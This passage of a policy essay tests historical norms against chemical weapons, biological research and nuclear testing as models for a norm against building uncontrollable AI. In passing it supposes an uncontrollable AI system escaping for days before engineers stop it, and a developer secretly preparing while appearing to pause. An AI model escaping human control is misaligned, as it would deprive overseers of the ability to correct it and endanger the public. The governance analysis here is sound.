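| Support from the leading powers | Not in the 1950s, partial later | Needed before anyone builds the system |
| A cost to violators | Leaders expected one, but nobody has tested it since 1945 | Uncertain, especially if the violator gains great power |

The nuclear norm began without two of these conditions, a shared belief in the harm and the support of the leading powers. It had time to acquire them because each crisis that passed without nuclear use strengthened the precedent, as Johnson's remark about the 19 years illustrates. Years without an uncontrollable AI system would strengthen a norm in the same way only once a developer could probably build one and openly chose not to.

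## Chemical weapons: a norm that was broken and survived

Chemical weapons are a better test than nuclear weapons of whether a norm of this kind would recover from a breach, because no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945. States have used chemical weapons many times since 1915, yet nearly every government still treats them as off limits. The first ban also came before anyone had made the weapon, as a norm against uncontrollable AI would have to.

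### A ban before the weapon

In 1899, governments at the International Peace Conference in The Hague agreed not to use gas shells, which nobody had yet developed. According to Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence*, the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. The agreement, *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas. It applied only to wars between countries that had joined it, and it stopped applying if a country outside the agreement entered the war. Britain did not join until August 1907, and the United States never joined.

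In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium. A cylinder is not a projectile, so Germany could claim that it had kept to the declaration's wording. It also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too, so the declaration had restrained neither side. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people during the war.

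After the First World War, chemical manufacturers in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win import tariffs, and military gas departments did the same to keep their funding. Opponents of gas spread the same frightening stories. As a result, people came to fear gas far more than its effects justified, even though soldiers can protect themselves against it better than against most modern weapons.

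At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, still proposed a complete ban on its first use. The other delegations agreed, partly because they thought they were only repeating the bans of 1899 and the Treaty of Versailles. The resulting treaty never came into force, but diplomats reused its gas clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war.

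Price's explanation of the norm rests on this sequence. The 1899 declaration made gas a category of its own, so opponents of gas in the 1920s could say they were restoring an old rule. Without it, they would have had to explain why gas deserved a ban when submarines and bombers did not, and Price and Tannenwald think the later agreements would have been unlikely. Nobody can test that, and the suffering of the war might have led to a ban by itself. But the experts in Washington knew all about the war and still saw no reason for a special rule, which supports Price.

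The Geneva Protocol had no inspectors or penalties, and countries could go on making and storing gas. Many joined on condition that they could use gas if it was used against them, so in practice the protocol banned only first use. The United States signed it but did not ratify it until 1975. During the 1926 Senate debate, David Reed argued that blinding an enemy with gas for an hour was kinder than using bayonets and shrapnel.

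### Why armies held back in the Second World War

Britain, Germany and the United States all had large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, but none of them used it against the others on the battlefield. Germany did, however, murder huge numbers of people with gas in its extermination camps, and Japan used gas against Chinese forces that could not retaliate with it.

Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. Each side warned the other that it would answer gas with gas. Germany had nerve agents and the Allies did not, but one of Germany's leading chemists told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. But this doesn't explain why the fear worked for gas and not for other weapons. Britain and Germany could also expect retaliation for bombing cities, and they bombed them anyway. The United States also did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the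 Pacific islands, where by Price and Tannenwald's account it would have been enormously effective and there was no threat of retaliation in kind. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, even though it was not a party to the Protocol.

Legro's explanation is that armies did not want to use gas. The German army planned to win through fast attacks. Gas seemed better suited to the trenches of the previous war, because it contaminated ground that attackers would have to cross and forced their own men to wear masks. Legro's comparison with the rule on submarine attacks strongly supports this view, because that rule collapsed when crews found fighting much easier without it.

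Price and Tannenwald reply that the armies' reluctance itself needs explaining. Legal and moral objections had prevented gas from becoming a standard weapon between the wars, so officers had less training with it and fewer plans to use it. This would make the norm an indirect cause of the military culture that Legro describes. That is plausible, but officers also had practical reasons to dislike gas, which could blow back on their own troops.

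One episode suggests both obstacles mattered. In July 1944, after German flying bombs began hitting London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas against Germany. He thought moral objections absurd, since everyone had used gas in the previous war. The chiefs advised against it, and Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". The chiefs had warned of retaliation, so the episode gives some support to all three explanations. Fear of retaliation probably explains most of the restraint between Britain and Germany. Price's argument is most useful for explaining why both governments saw the first use of gas as a threshold.

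### Ethiopia and Iraq

Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36. The League of Nations had already imposed sanctions for the invasion, but they excluded oil, and the League lifted them after Italy won. Many people then expected gas to be used routinely in the next European war. Others thought different rules applied to wars against colonised peoples, a prejudice Italy exploited by claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation.

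Iraq used gas extensively in its war with Iran in the 1980s. It admitted this only in the last year of the war, when it said it supported the general ban but had a right to defend its territory. The UN Security Council condemned the use of gas but did not punish Iraq, and several governments continued to help Iraq because they feared an Iranian victory. In March 1988, Iraqi forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a gas attack on the town of Halabja.

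The world's response came mostly after the war. In January 1989, 149 countries met in Paris and reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. Four years later, governments opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature. It bans making and storing chemical weapons as well as using them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections. The convention now has 193 members. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) records that they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023.

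The norm against using chemical weapons had thus become a norm against building them, 94 years after the Hague declaration. This is encouraging, but it took two world wars and the gassing of Iranians and Kurds. Since the Convention came into force in 1997, binding treaty obligations and inspectors have also backed the norm, so its recent history is weaker evidence of what an unwritten norm could do.

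### Syria

In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) points out that more than 100,000 earlier casualties in the Syrian war had not provoked foreign governments to act, but this attack did. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria then joined the Convention and handed over the weapons it had declared. Both the government and the rebels denied responsibility for the attack. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo.

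That was too hopeful about Syria. Its forces kept using chemical weapons, and in 2017 and 2018 the United States bombed Syrian military sites in response. In April 2021 the Convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights. In January 2026 the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, three years after Syria joined the Convention, injuring 35 people. Investigators took more than nine years to reach this conclusion.

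The government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, and its successors have let inspectors back in. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declared programme are still unresolved, and inspectors may have over 100 more places to visit. In January 2026 they went to see 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base, but someone had removed them the month before and reportedly scrapped them.

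### Ukraine and other recent allegations

Most of the confirmed evidence from the war in Ukraine concerns CS, a tear gas that the Convention allows police to use but bans as a method of warfare. The OPCW has visited Ukraine three times and confirmed CS in battlefield samples several times, but it has not said who used it. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* explains that the OPCW's mandate was only to establish whether the CS grenades had been found along the front line.

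Ukraine blames Russia and had counted over 10,000 breaches by October 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Ukraine (2026) put the total above 12,500 the following March. The British statement also says that Dutch and German intelligence services believe Russia is escalating its use of chemical weapons. Russia makes similar accusations against Ukraine. Aleshin (2026), in *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия*, reports for a Russian state broadcaster that Moscow accuses Ukrainian forces of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent, in January and April 2026.

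In November 2026 the OPCW published a 79-page Ukrainian investigation that blames Russian troops for a CS attack in 2024. The OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, while Russia's envoy said the case rested on a fabricated Telegram post (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). Officials from 34 countries and the EU urged Russia to stop (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia*, 2026). The same week, Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111 (UNN, *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ*, 2026).

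Losing a vote harms Russia only slightly, and some countries may have voted against it because of the invasion itself. Other cases remain open. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. The OPCW has also received allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, but it cannot investigate on its own initiative and says no member has sent a sufficiently substantiated request.

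### Whether denial is a sign of life

Price thinks denials help the norm. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he says that violators who refused to acknowledge using gas contributed to the idea that its use is aberrant. The history partly supports him. Germany defended gas openly in 1915, and an American senator could still call it humane a decade later. Italy and Iraq asked only for an exception to the norm. Today the governments accused of using chemical weapons deny it.

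But a government gives up very little by denying that it used chemical weapons. Syria denied using them, joined the Convention and then used them again. A denial shows that a government expects disapproval and would rather avoid it, but not that the disapproval is strong enough to change what the government does.

Better evidence would be a violator giving up something useful to keep its denials believable. After 2013 Syria relied largely on chlorine, which is far less deadly than sarin and has many ordinary uses. The OPCW's findings in Ukraine concern tear gas, not nerve agents. The norm may therefore be limiting how far violators go, but there are other explanations. Syria had handed over much of its sarin, and tear gas may be all an army needs to drive soldiers out of a trench. On balance, the norm against chemical weapons survives in that no government argues against it, but it offers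 poor protection to people whose enemies are willing to lie.

A company accused of building uncontrollable AI could deny it even more easily, because there would be no soil sample to test.

### What carries over to AI

The Hague declaration shows that governments can prohibit a technology before it exists, but they did so when little seemed to be at stake. The leading AI countries and companies already believe that a great deal is at stake. An early declaration on AI might still be possible, because a government confident that its own companies will keep control of their systems would see no loss in condemning systems that nobody can control. Campaigners could later hold it to those words, as opponents of gas did in the 1920s. They should avoid wording as narrow as "projectiles", since a ban on one route to uncontrollable AI would leave developers free to take another.

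The chemical case is also a reason not to insist on an unwritten norm. The Washington treaty never took effect and the Geneva Protocol had no means of enforcement, yet both gave people a text to cite. The Protocol even influenced the United States, which had not ratified it. A nonbinding declaration on AI could be useful in the same way.

The lesson that a norm can recover from a breach is much harder to apply to AI. Gas attacks killed many people but left governments able to condemn them and write better rules, and the worst attacks helped produce the strongest agreements. A norm against uncontrollable AI could recover this way only if the breach were limited, such as a system that escaped for a few days before engineers stopped it.

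The table scores the chemical norm against the six conditions, before and after the 1993 Convention made it a norm against building.

| Condition | 1925 to 1992 | Since 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Yes for lethal gas, disputed for tear gas | Clearer, though chlorine and tear gas have legal uses |
| Visible breaches | Usually, since gas leaves victims and traces | Yes for use, but blame can take years; hidden stocks are harder to find |
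| Shared belief in the harm | Strong, and partly exaggerated | Strong |
| A small gain from cheating | Yes against troops with masks, no against unprotected people | Much the same |
| Support from the leading powers | Partial, as the United States ratified only in 1975 | All have joined, but many governments accuse Russia of breaches |
| A cost to violators | Retaliation between equals, very little for Italy or Iraq | Air strikes, sanctions and lost votes, applied unevenly |

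States mostly broke the norm where the last three conditions were weakest. Italy, Japan and Iraq all used gas on people who had poor protection and little or no ability to reply in kind, and the leading powers did little to punish them. The same conditions are weak for uncontrollable AI, and a norm against building it could not fail in some places while holding in others, as the chemical norm has.

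## Moratoria on biological research

Biologists have several times asked one another not to make something at all. These requests are closer to a norm against uncontrollable AI than the norms against nuclear and chemical weapons, which began as limits on what armies could use in war. Biologists have made them about certain combinations of genes, more contagious bird flu, cloned people, children with edited genes and, since 2024, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Most of the people they asked to stop were ambitious researchers with rivals, as AI researchers are.

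### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and infect people, so Berg postponed the experiment.

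In April 1974 Berg and a few other scientists met at MIT and agreed to ask the whole field to hold back until an international conference could assess the hazards. Their appeal, published that July, covered only the experiments they thought most dangerous. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant.

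Many scientists protested against the recombinant DNA moratorium, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim that everyone complied can only mean that no breach came to light. Soviet biologists attended the conference that followed while their government was secretly expanding its germ-weapons programme.

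The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They decided that most of the experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk, but that a few should stay off limits. The precautions included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these decisions into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. It began relaxing them within a few years, as evidence grew that the work was safer than people had feared.

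### The case against Asilomar

Some historians think Asilomar does not deserve its heroic reputation. Susan Wright, for example, argued that the scientists reduced a political question to one of laboratory safety to keep control of the answer. The organisers chose who came and left germ warfare and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. Research resumed after a short halt, and bills to regulate the field failed in Congress. Money was also at stake. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, and one of the technique's inventors helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

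Defenders of Asilomar can reply that seven months is a long time in a field where several laboratories are competing for the same result, and that nobody had the power to make them wait. The patent covered a method that its inventors had already developed, so applying for it did not breach the moratorium. The 1976 guidelines were also strict enough that James Watson, who had signed the original appeal, came to regret the whole effort. Scientists did not keep complete control either, because in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents examined it.

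Scientists wanted to govern themselves, which probably helped the moratorium before the Asilomar conference hold, because one accident or flagrant breach could have led legislators to intervene. AI companies that fear regulation might have a similar reason to restrain one another. But the researchers agreed only to a delay until the conference. Their moratorium is good evidence that rivals can stop for a few months without enforcement, but not that they would permanently give up something valuable.

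### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details of the methods, but it later reversed its position, and both papers appeared in 2012.

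In January 2012, during that dispute, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more contagious among mammals. They extended the pause, which lasted a year with no known breach. The experiments were still about as dangerous when the researchers ended the pause themselves in January 2013, saying that governments had had time to consider the issue.

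The US government imposed the second halt. In 2014, staff at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more contagious or more deadly, and it asked privately funded researchers to stop as well. NIH exempted some projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for such proposals. Reviewers soon allowed Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories to resume their flu work.

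In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that again suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, until officials wrote a new policy. The order also ended American funding for such work in China and Iran. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal grants for up to five years.

Flu scientists have never agreed that these experiments are wrong. Some think the experiments help predict pandemics, while others think they might cause one. This disagreement is probably why restraint has depended on who was president. A funding pause can be strict, but it applies only to grant holders, and the next administration can end it. If AI researchers stay as divided as flu scientists, any halt they manage may be just as short-lived.

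### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult sheep. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to refrain from it. UNESCO's members declared human reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity that November, and the Council of Europe opened a binding ban for signature in 1998.

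Almost every government wanted a worldwide ban on cloning babies, but they could not agree on a treaty. The United States and others insisted that the treaty also forbid cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a nonbinding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Dozens of countries have their own bans. The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, though some states forbid it.

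As far as anyone knows, the norm has held for nearly 30 years. In 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced any evidence.

The halt on human reproductive cloning has lasted the longest of the five, but it is weaker evidence of a norm than its length suggests, because people had very little to gain by breaking it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. When Chinese scientists first cloned monkeys by a similar method, in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to get two live infants. Hardly anyone had a reason to accept those odds for a human child. Infertile couples could use IVF or donors, and researchers who wanted stem cells matched to a patient learned in 2007 to make them from ordinary skin cells.

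The failed treaty may be more instructive for AI. Governments agreed on the core prohibition but lost the chance to make it binding because some of them tried to add a second, disputed one. Campaigners who combine a ban on uncontrollable AI with limits on more ordinary systems run the same risk.

### Editing embryos

The gene-editing tool CRISPR lets scientists change chosen stretches of DNA. If they edit an embryo, the child will carry the changes in almost every cell, including eggs or sperm, and may pass them on to their own children. In December 2015 scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. They said laboratory research could continue, avoided the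 word "moratorium" and set no end date.

The US Congress imposed a firmer obstacle. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reported that a June 2015 House spending bill would have barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from spending money to evaluate embryo editing. Congress has renewed a version of this clause every year, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Because the agency cannot consider an application, nobody can lawfully begin a trial.

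In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, including more than a hundred in China who signed an open letter within a day. His university dismissed him. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

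He Jiankui had prepared a defence of his embryo editing in advance, citing a 2017 report from the US National Academies that left room for trials under strict conditions. He was therefore disputing how the norm applied more than whether there should be one. Political scientists look for this kind of defence when they want to know whether a norm exists. The norm grew stronger after he broke it. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy, but Russian health officials called it premature, and there is no sign that he went ahead.

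Several American scientists knew or suspected what He Jiankui was planning. Some advised him against it, but none raised the alarm publicly. In a small community, colleagues are the most likely to hear of a breach, but they may also be friends who feel bound to keep it secret.

### The companies that want to try again

The next challenge came from businesses. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie unveiled a company that NPR (2025) described as the first to announce publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. She told NPR that she wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband backed another start-up, Preventive, according to a press report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. People familiar with the company said it had identified a couple with a genetic disease who were interested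 in taking part. Preventive says it wants to find out whether editing can be safe. A Republican senator expressed "deep concern" about its reported plans in a letter to the US health secretary (Cornyn (2025), in *Sen. Cornyn Letter to HHS on Embryonic Gene Editing*).

Two of these companies, Tie's first company, by then called Manhattan Genomics, and the Californian start-up Bootstrap Bio, soon shut down because of money problems and internal conflict, according to an April 2026 article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie had already started another, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reported that by September Origin was testing its technology on cells in New York and hoped to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the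 risks. In June 2026, *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* (Dattaro, 2026) described work by American scientists who had used a more precise technique on embryos not meant for pregnancy.

The norm can't be credited with the two closures, since many start-ups fail and demand is small. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States involve couples who would otherwise pass a serious single-gene disorder to every embryo. Other couples at risk can usually test their embryos and choose an unaffected one.

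Enhancement would be a far bigger market. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, the biologist and company founder Max Berry told the audience that treating disease offered little benefit and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Berry suggested doing the work abroad and thought it might take one to two years with enough money. Leaders of three gene-therapy societies estimated that merely understanding the risks would take much longer than a decade. One of the meeting's organisers told Undark that he hoped a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of surviving AI. Someone can therefore want a norm against building uncontrollable AI while working to weaken the norm against human enhancement.

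The 2015 statement forbade editing only until certain conditions were met, so a company can accept it and still argue that the conditions have been met. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence similarly calls for a ban until there is scientific consensus on safety. If that norm caught on, rivals would probably spend more time arguing that their own systems met the condition than attacking the norm, so someone other than the developer would have to decide whether a system met it.

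### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of DNA and almost entirely the same form of the amino acids that make up proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

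Nobody has made a mirror organism. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to in the next 10 to 30 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars.

In December 2024, 38 prominent researchers warned that mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the scientists who now oppose creating them come from China, Europe and the United States, and include several who had previously tried to. Opposition from scientists who tried to create these bacteria is better evidence of a norm than signatures from people who work on something else. The EU, the United States and China all funded mirror-life projects, some as recently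 as 2019, but BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* found no research group known to be working on one today.

In February 2025, scientists returned to Asilomar, 50 years after the conference there on recombinant DNA. Think Global Health reports that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers then signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it posed no severe risk. Official bodies have done less. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror life to its guidance on research that people could misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who wants a moratorium, was disappointed that none followed immediately.

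Meanwhile, scientists are developing more of the components needed to make mirror organisms. In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board warned that laboratories had already built enzymes that can copy mirror-image genetic material. In November, Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported on a possible way to detect mirror organisms, but this would help only after someone had made one.

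Scientists disagree most about where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins cannot reproduce, and they may make good drugs because they last longer in the body. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins in a cell, could make those drugs cheaper to produce, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. Sebastian Oehm, whose company works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome". Oehm wants the line far enough back that crossing it slightly would not endanger anyone. Groups in the catastrophe games failed to leave themselves such a margin even after a warning.

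The biochemist David Perrin thinks the danger is exaggerated. He points to animal studies in which short mirror-image chains of amino acids provoked strong immune responses, and argues that some common antibiotics would still work. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) also reported his complaint that the warning did not discuss the immune system in enough depth. He may be right. But the dispute has not weakened the halt much, because even someone who thinks mirror bacteria are fairly harmless has little reason to spend half a billion dollars on making one. Sceptics about AI risk, by contrast, would be giving up something they see as extremely valuable if they abstained.

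The norm against creating mirror life is two years old and has not faced a real test, because nobody can break it yet. Some of the scientists who promoted it doubt that self-restraint will be enough and want governments to act before the technology is ready. One proposal would restrict sales of long pieces of mirror DNA.

### What held the researchers back

Funders have been the most dependable enforcers. Under the 1976 guidelines, a university that ignored the rules risked losing its NIH funding, so it had a reason to watch its own staff. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist in California, tried recombinant genes on two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost research grants and gave up a senior post. Enforcement through funding needed no new law or international inspectors, but it worked only on people who needed the money. The guidelines did not bind privately funded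 companies, although many followed them, and a start-up with billionaire backers does not need NIH funding.

Patent owners can partly fill that gap. The Broad Institute, which licenses some of the most precise editing tools, told Undark that its written licences prohibit using the tools to make heritable changes to human embryos. A company that ignored this would risk a lawsuit and might have trouble attracting investors.

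Journals have less power. No leading journal published He Jiankui's account of the twins, which denied him some of the credit he wanted, but the girls had already been born. Editors held back the two bird flu papers for months and then printed them. A journal's refusal may deter a scientist who wants recognition, but it won't deter someone who plans to sell the result.

Professional standing matters earlier, because researchers depend on colleagues for jobs, references and invitations from the start. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, makes a similar point about biological weapons, which scientists could not admit to working on. This pressure is strongest in fields small enough for people to know one another, and it works only if they agree about what is shameful. Geneticists mostly agreed that creating gene-edited babies was shameful, but flu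 researchers disagreed about experiments that made bird flu transmissible between ferrets.

All these pressures worked best when there was little to gain. Trager argues that governments accepted the bans on chemical and biological weapons more easily because some powerful countries considered other weapons more effective. The five research halts fit this pattern. The recombinant DNA moratorium covered the most promising work of the five and lasted seven months. Human cloning, which almost nobody needed, has remained off limits since 1997. Five cases are limited evidence, and the scientists of 1974 never meant their pause to last longer. Even so, researchers did not permanently give up a highly profitable technology in any of them.

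The table scores the five cases against the six conditions.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Cloning | Embryo editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | Fairly, since the letter named types of experiment | Disputed | Yes, a cloned baby | Yes, a pregnancy | Yes for a living cell, disputed for ribosomes |
| Visible breaches | Only if colleagues talked | Usually on publication | Only after a birth, if then | He Jiankui's came out after the birth | Unknown |
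| Shared belief in the harm | Enough for a short halt | No | Strong | Strong on safety, weaker on principle | Strong, with some dissent |
| A small gain from cheating | A head start on rivals | Scientific credit | Yes | Yes for disease, perhaps not for enhancement | Yes |
| Support from the leading powers | Yes, through funding rules | The US, on and off | Broad, but no world treaty | Both the US and China | Scientists in both, little from governments |
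| A cost to violators | Lost grants | Lost grants | Prison in some countries | Prison in China, no FDA approval in the US | So far only disapproval |

Breaches of all these moratoria were hard to detect. The norms survived anyway because a secret breach offered little gain and was unlikely to cause a disaster before others learned of it. He Jiankui's experiment put a few children at risk, which was a serious wrong, but others could still punish him and tighten the rules.

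### Which of these supports AI has

The moratoria in biology relied mainly on funders and journals, which have little leverage over frontier AI. The leading AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no public agency can stop a project by withholding a grant. They also publish what they like on their own websites, so a journal's refusal would have little effect. The possible profits are enormous. Trager sees a trade-off between safety and performance in AI that tempts competitors to cut corners, and he concludes more generally that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful".

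AI research may also have a small community. The people able to train the most advanced systems studied at many of the same universities and move between the same few companies. A company that lost their respect might struggle to hire, which would hurt it sooner than a fine. But these researchers would first have to agree about the danger, and at present they are divided, more like the flu researchers than the geneticists. They would also have to speak up more readily than the people who knew about the gene-edited twins.

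Suppliers might enforce a norm in place of funders. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers, and many developers rent them from cloud companies. A supplier could write a condition into its contracts, as the Broad Institute did with its licences. But several of the largest cloud companies build advanced AI themselves or own shares in firms that do, so they would have a conflict of interest.

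Substitutes offer more hope. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without creating mirror bacteria, and companies could likewise sell useful AI that people can still correct. If controllable systems gave customers most of what they want, there would be less to gain by building uncontrollable ones. The comparison is limited, however, because a company that keeps improving a controllable AI system might end up with one it cannot control, whereas improving a mirror-image protein does not turn it into a bacterium.

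## Whether secret building can be detected: nuclear tests, Soviet germ weapons and AI training

An unwritten norm has no inspectors, so breaches must be discovered in other ways, and how easily that happens depends on the technology. Instruments on other continents can detect the tremors from a nuclear explosion, and the main nuclear powers have observed a moratorium on testing since the 1990s, although the treaty banning tests is not in force. Germ weapons are easier to hide because a government can make them in what looks like a vaccine factory, as the Soviet Union did for years after joining a treaty against them.

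### The first halt in nuclear testing

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could identify most underground explosions of five kilotons or more, a third as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built the posts, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated a treaty.

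The halt lasted almost three years. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce it first. France, which had never joined the halt, exploded four bombs in the Sahara in 1960 and 1961. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did so two days later. By early November it had exploded more than 50 bombs, including the most powerful ever.

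Everyone could see that the halt was over, but the United States could not respond in kind right away. It held a small underground test within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a large atmospheric series. Soviet engineers must have prepared for months while their diplomats were still negotiating, and seismographs could not detect those preparations. An AI company could use a pause in the same way, by designing its next system, collecting the data and reserving the chips. It would keep to the pause until the day it left, and then have a head start on everyone who had paused in earnest.

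The rule against tests also left some doubt about what counted as a test. From 1960 the Los Alamos weapons laboratory secretly carried out dozens of experiments whose nuclear reactions released less energy than a few kilograms of explosive, and American officials decided that these were not weapons tests.

Still, the halt led to a more durable ban in 1963, when the three governments agreed to stop tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions with its own instruments. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

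### Restraint since the 1990s

The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. That year governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The treaty has 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), but it cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

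This restraint is not a pure case of an unwritten norm. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) points out that signatories already have a legal duty not to test, because a test would defeat the treaty's purpose. India and Pakistan are better evidence of an unwritten norm, since neither has signed the treaty and neither has tested since a short series in 1998 (Hall, *30 years later*, 2026). But both faced sanctions after their tests, so they also had practical reasons to stop. North Korea, the only other country to test since 1996, stopped in 2017.

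The United States also gives up little by abstaining. It conducted more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests and can now use simulations to learn much of what once required an explosion. Specialists interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge. The norm against testing therefore benefits the country that is ahead, as a pause on superintelligence might.

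### How monitors detect a nuclear test

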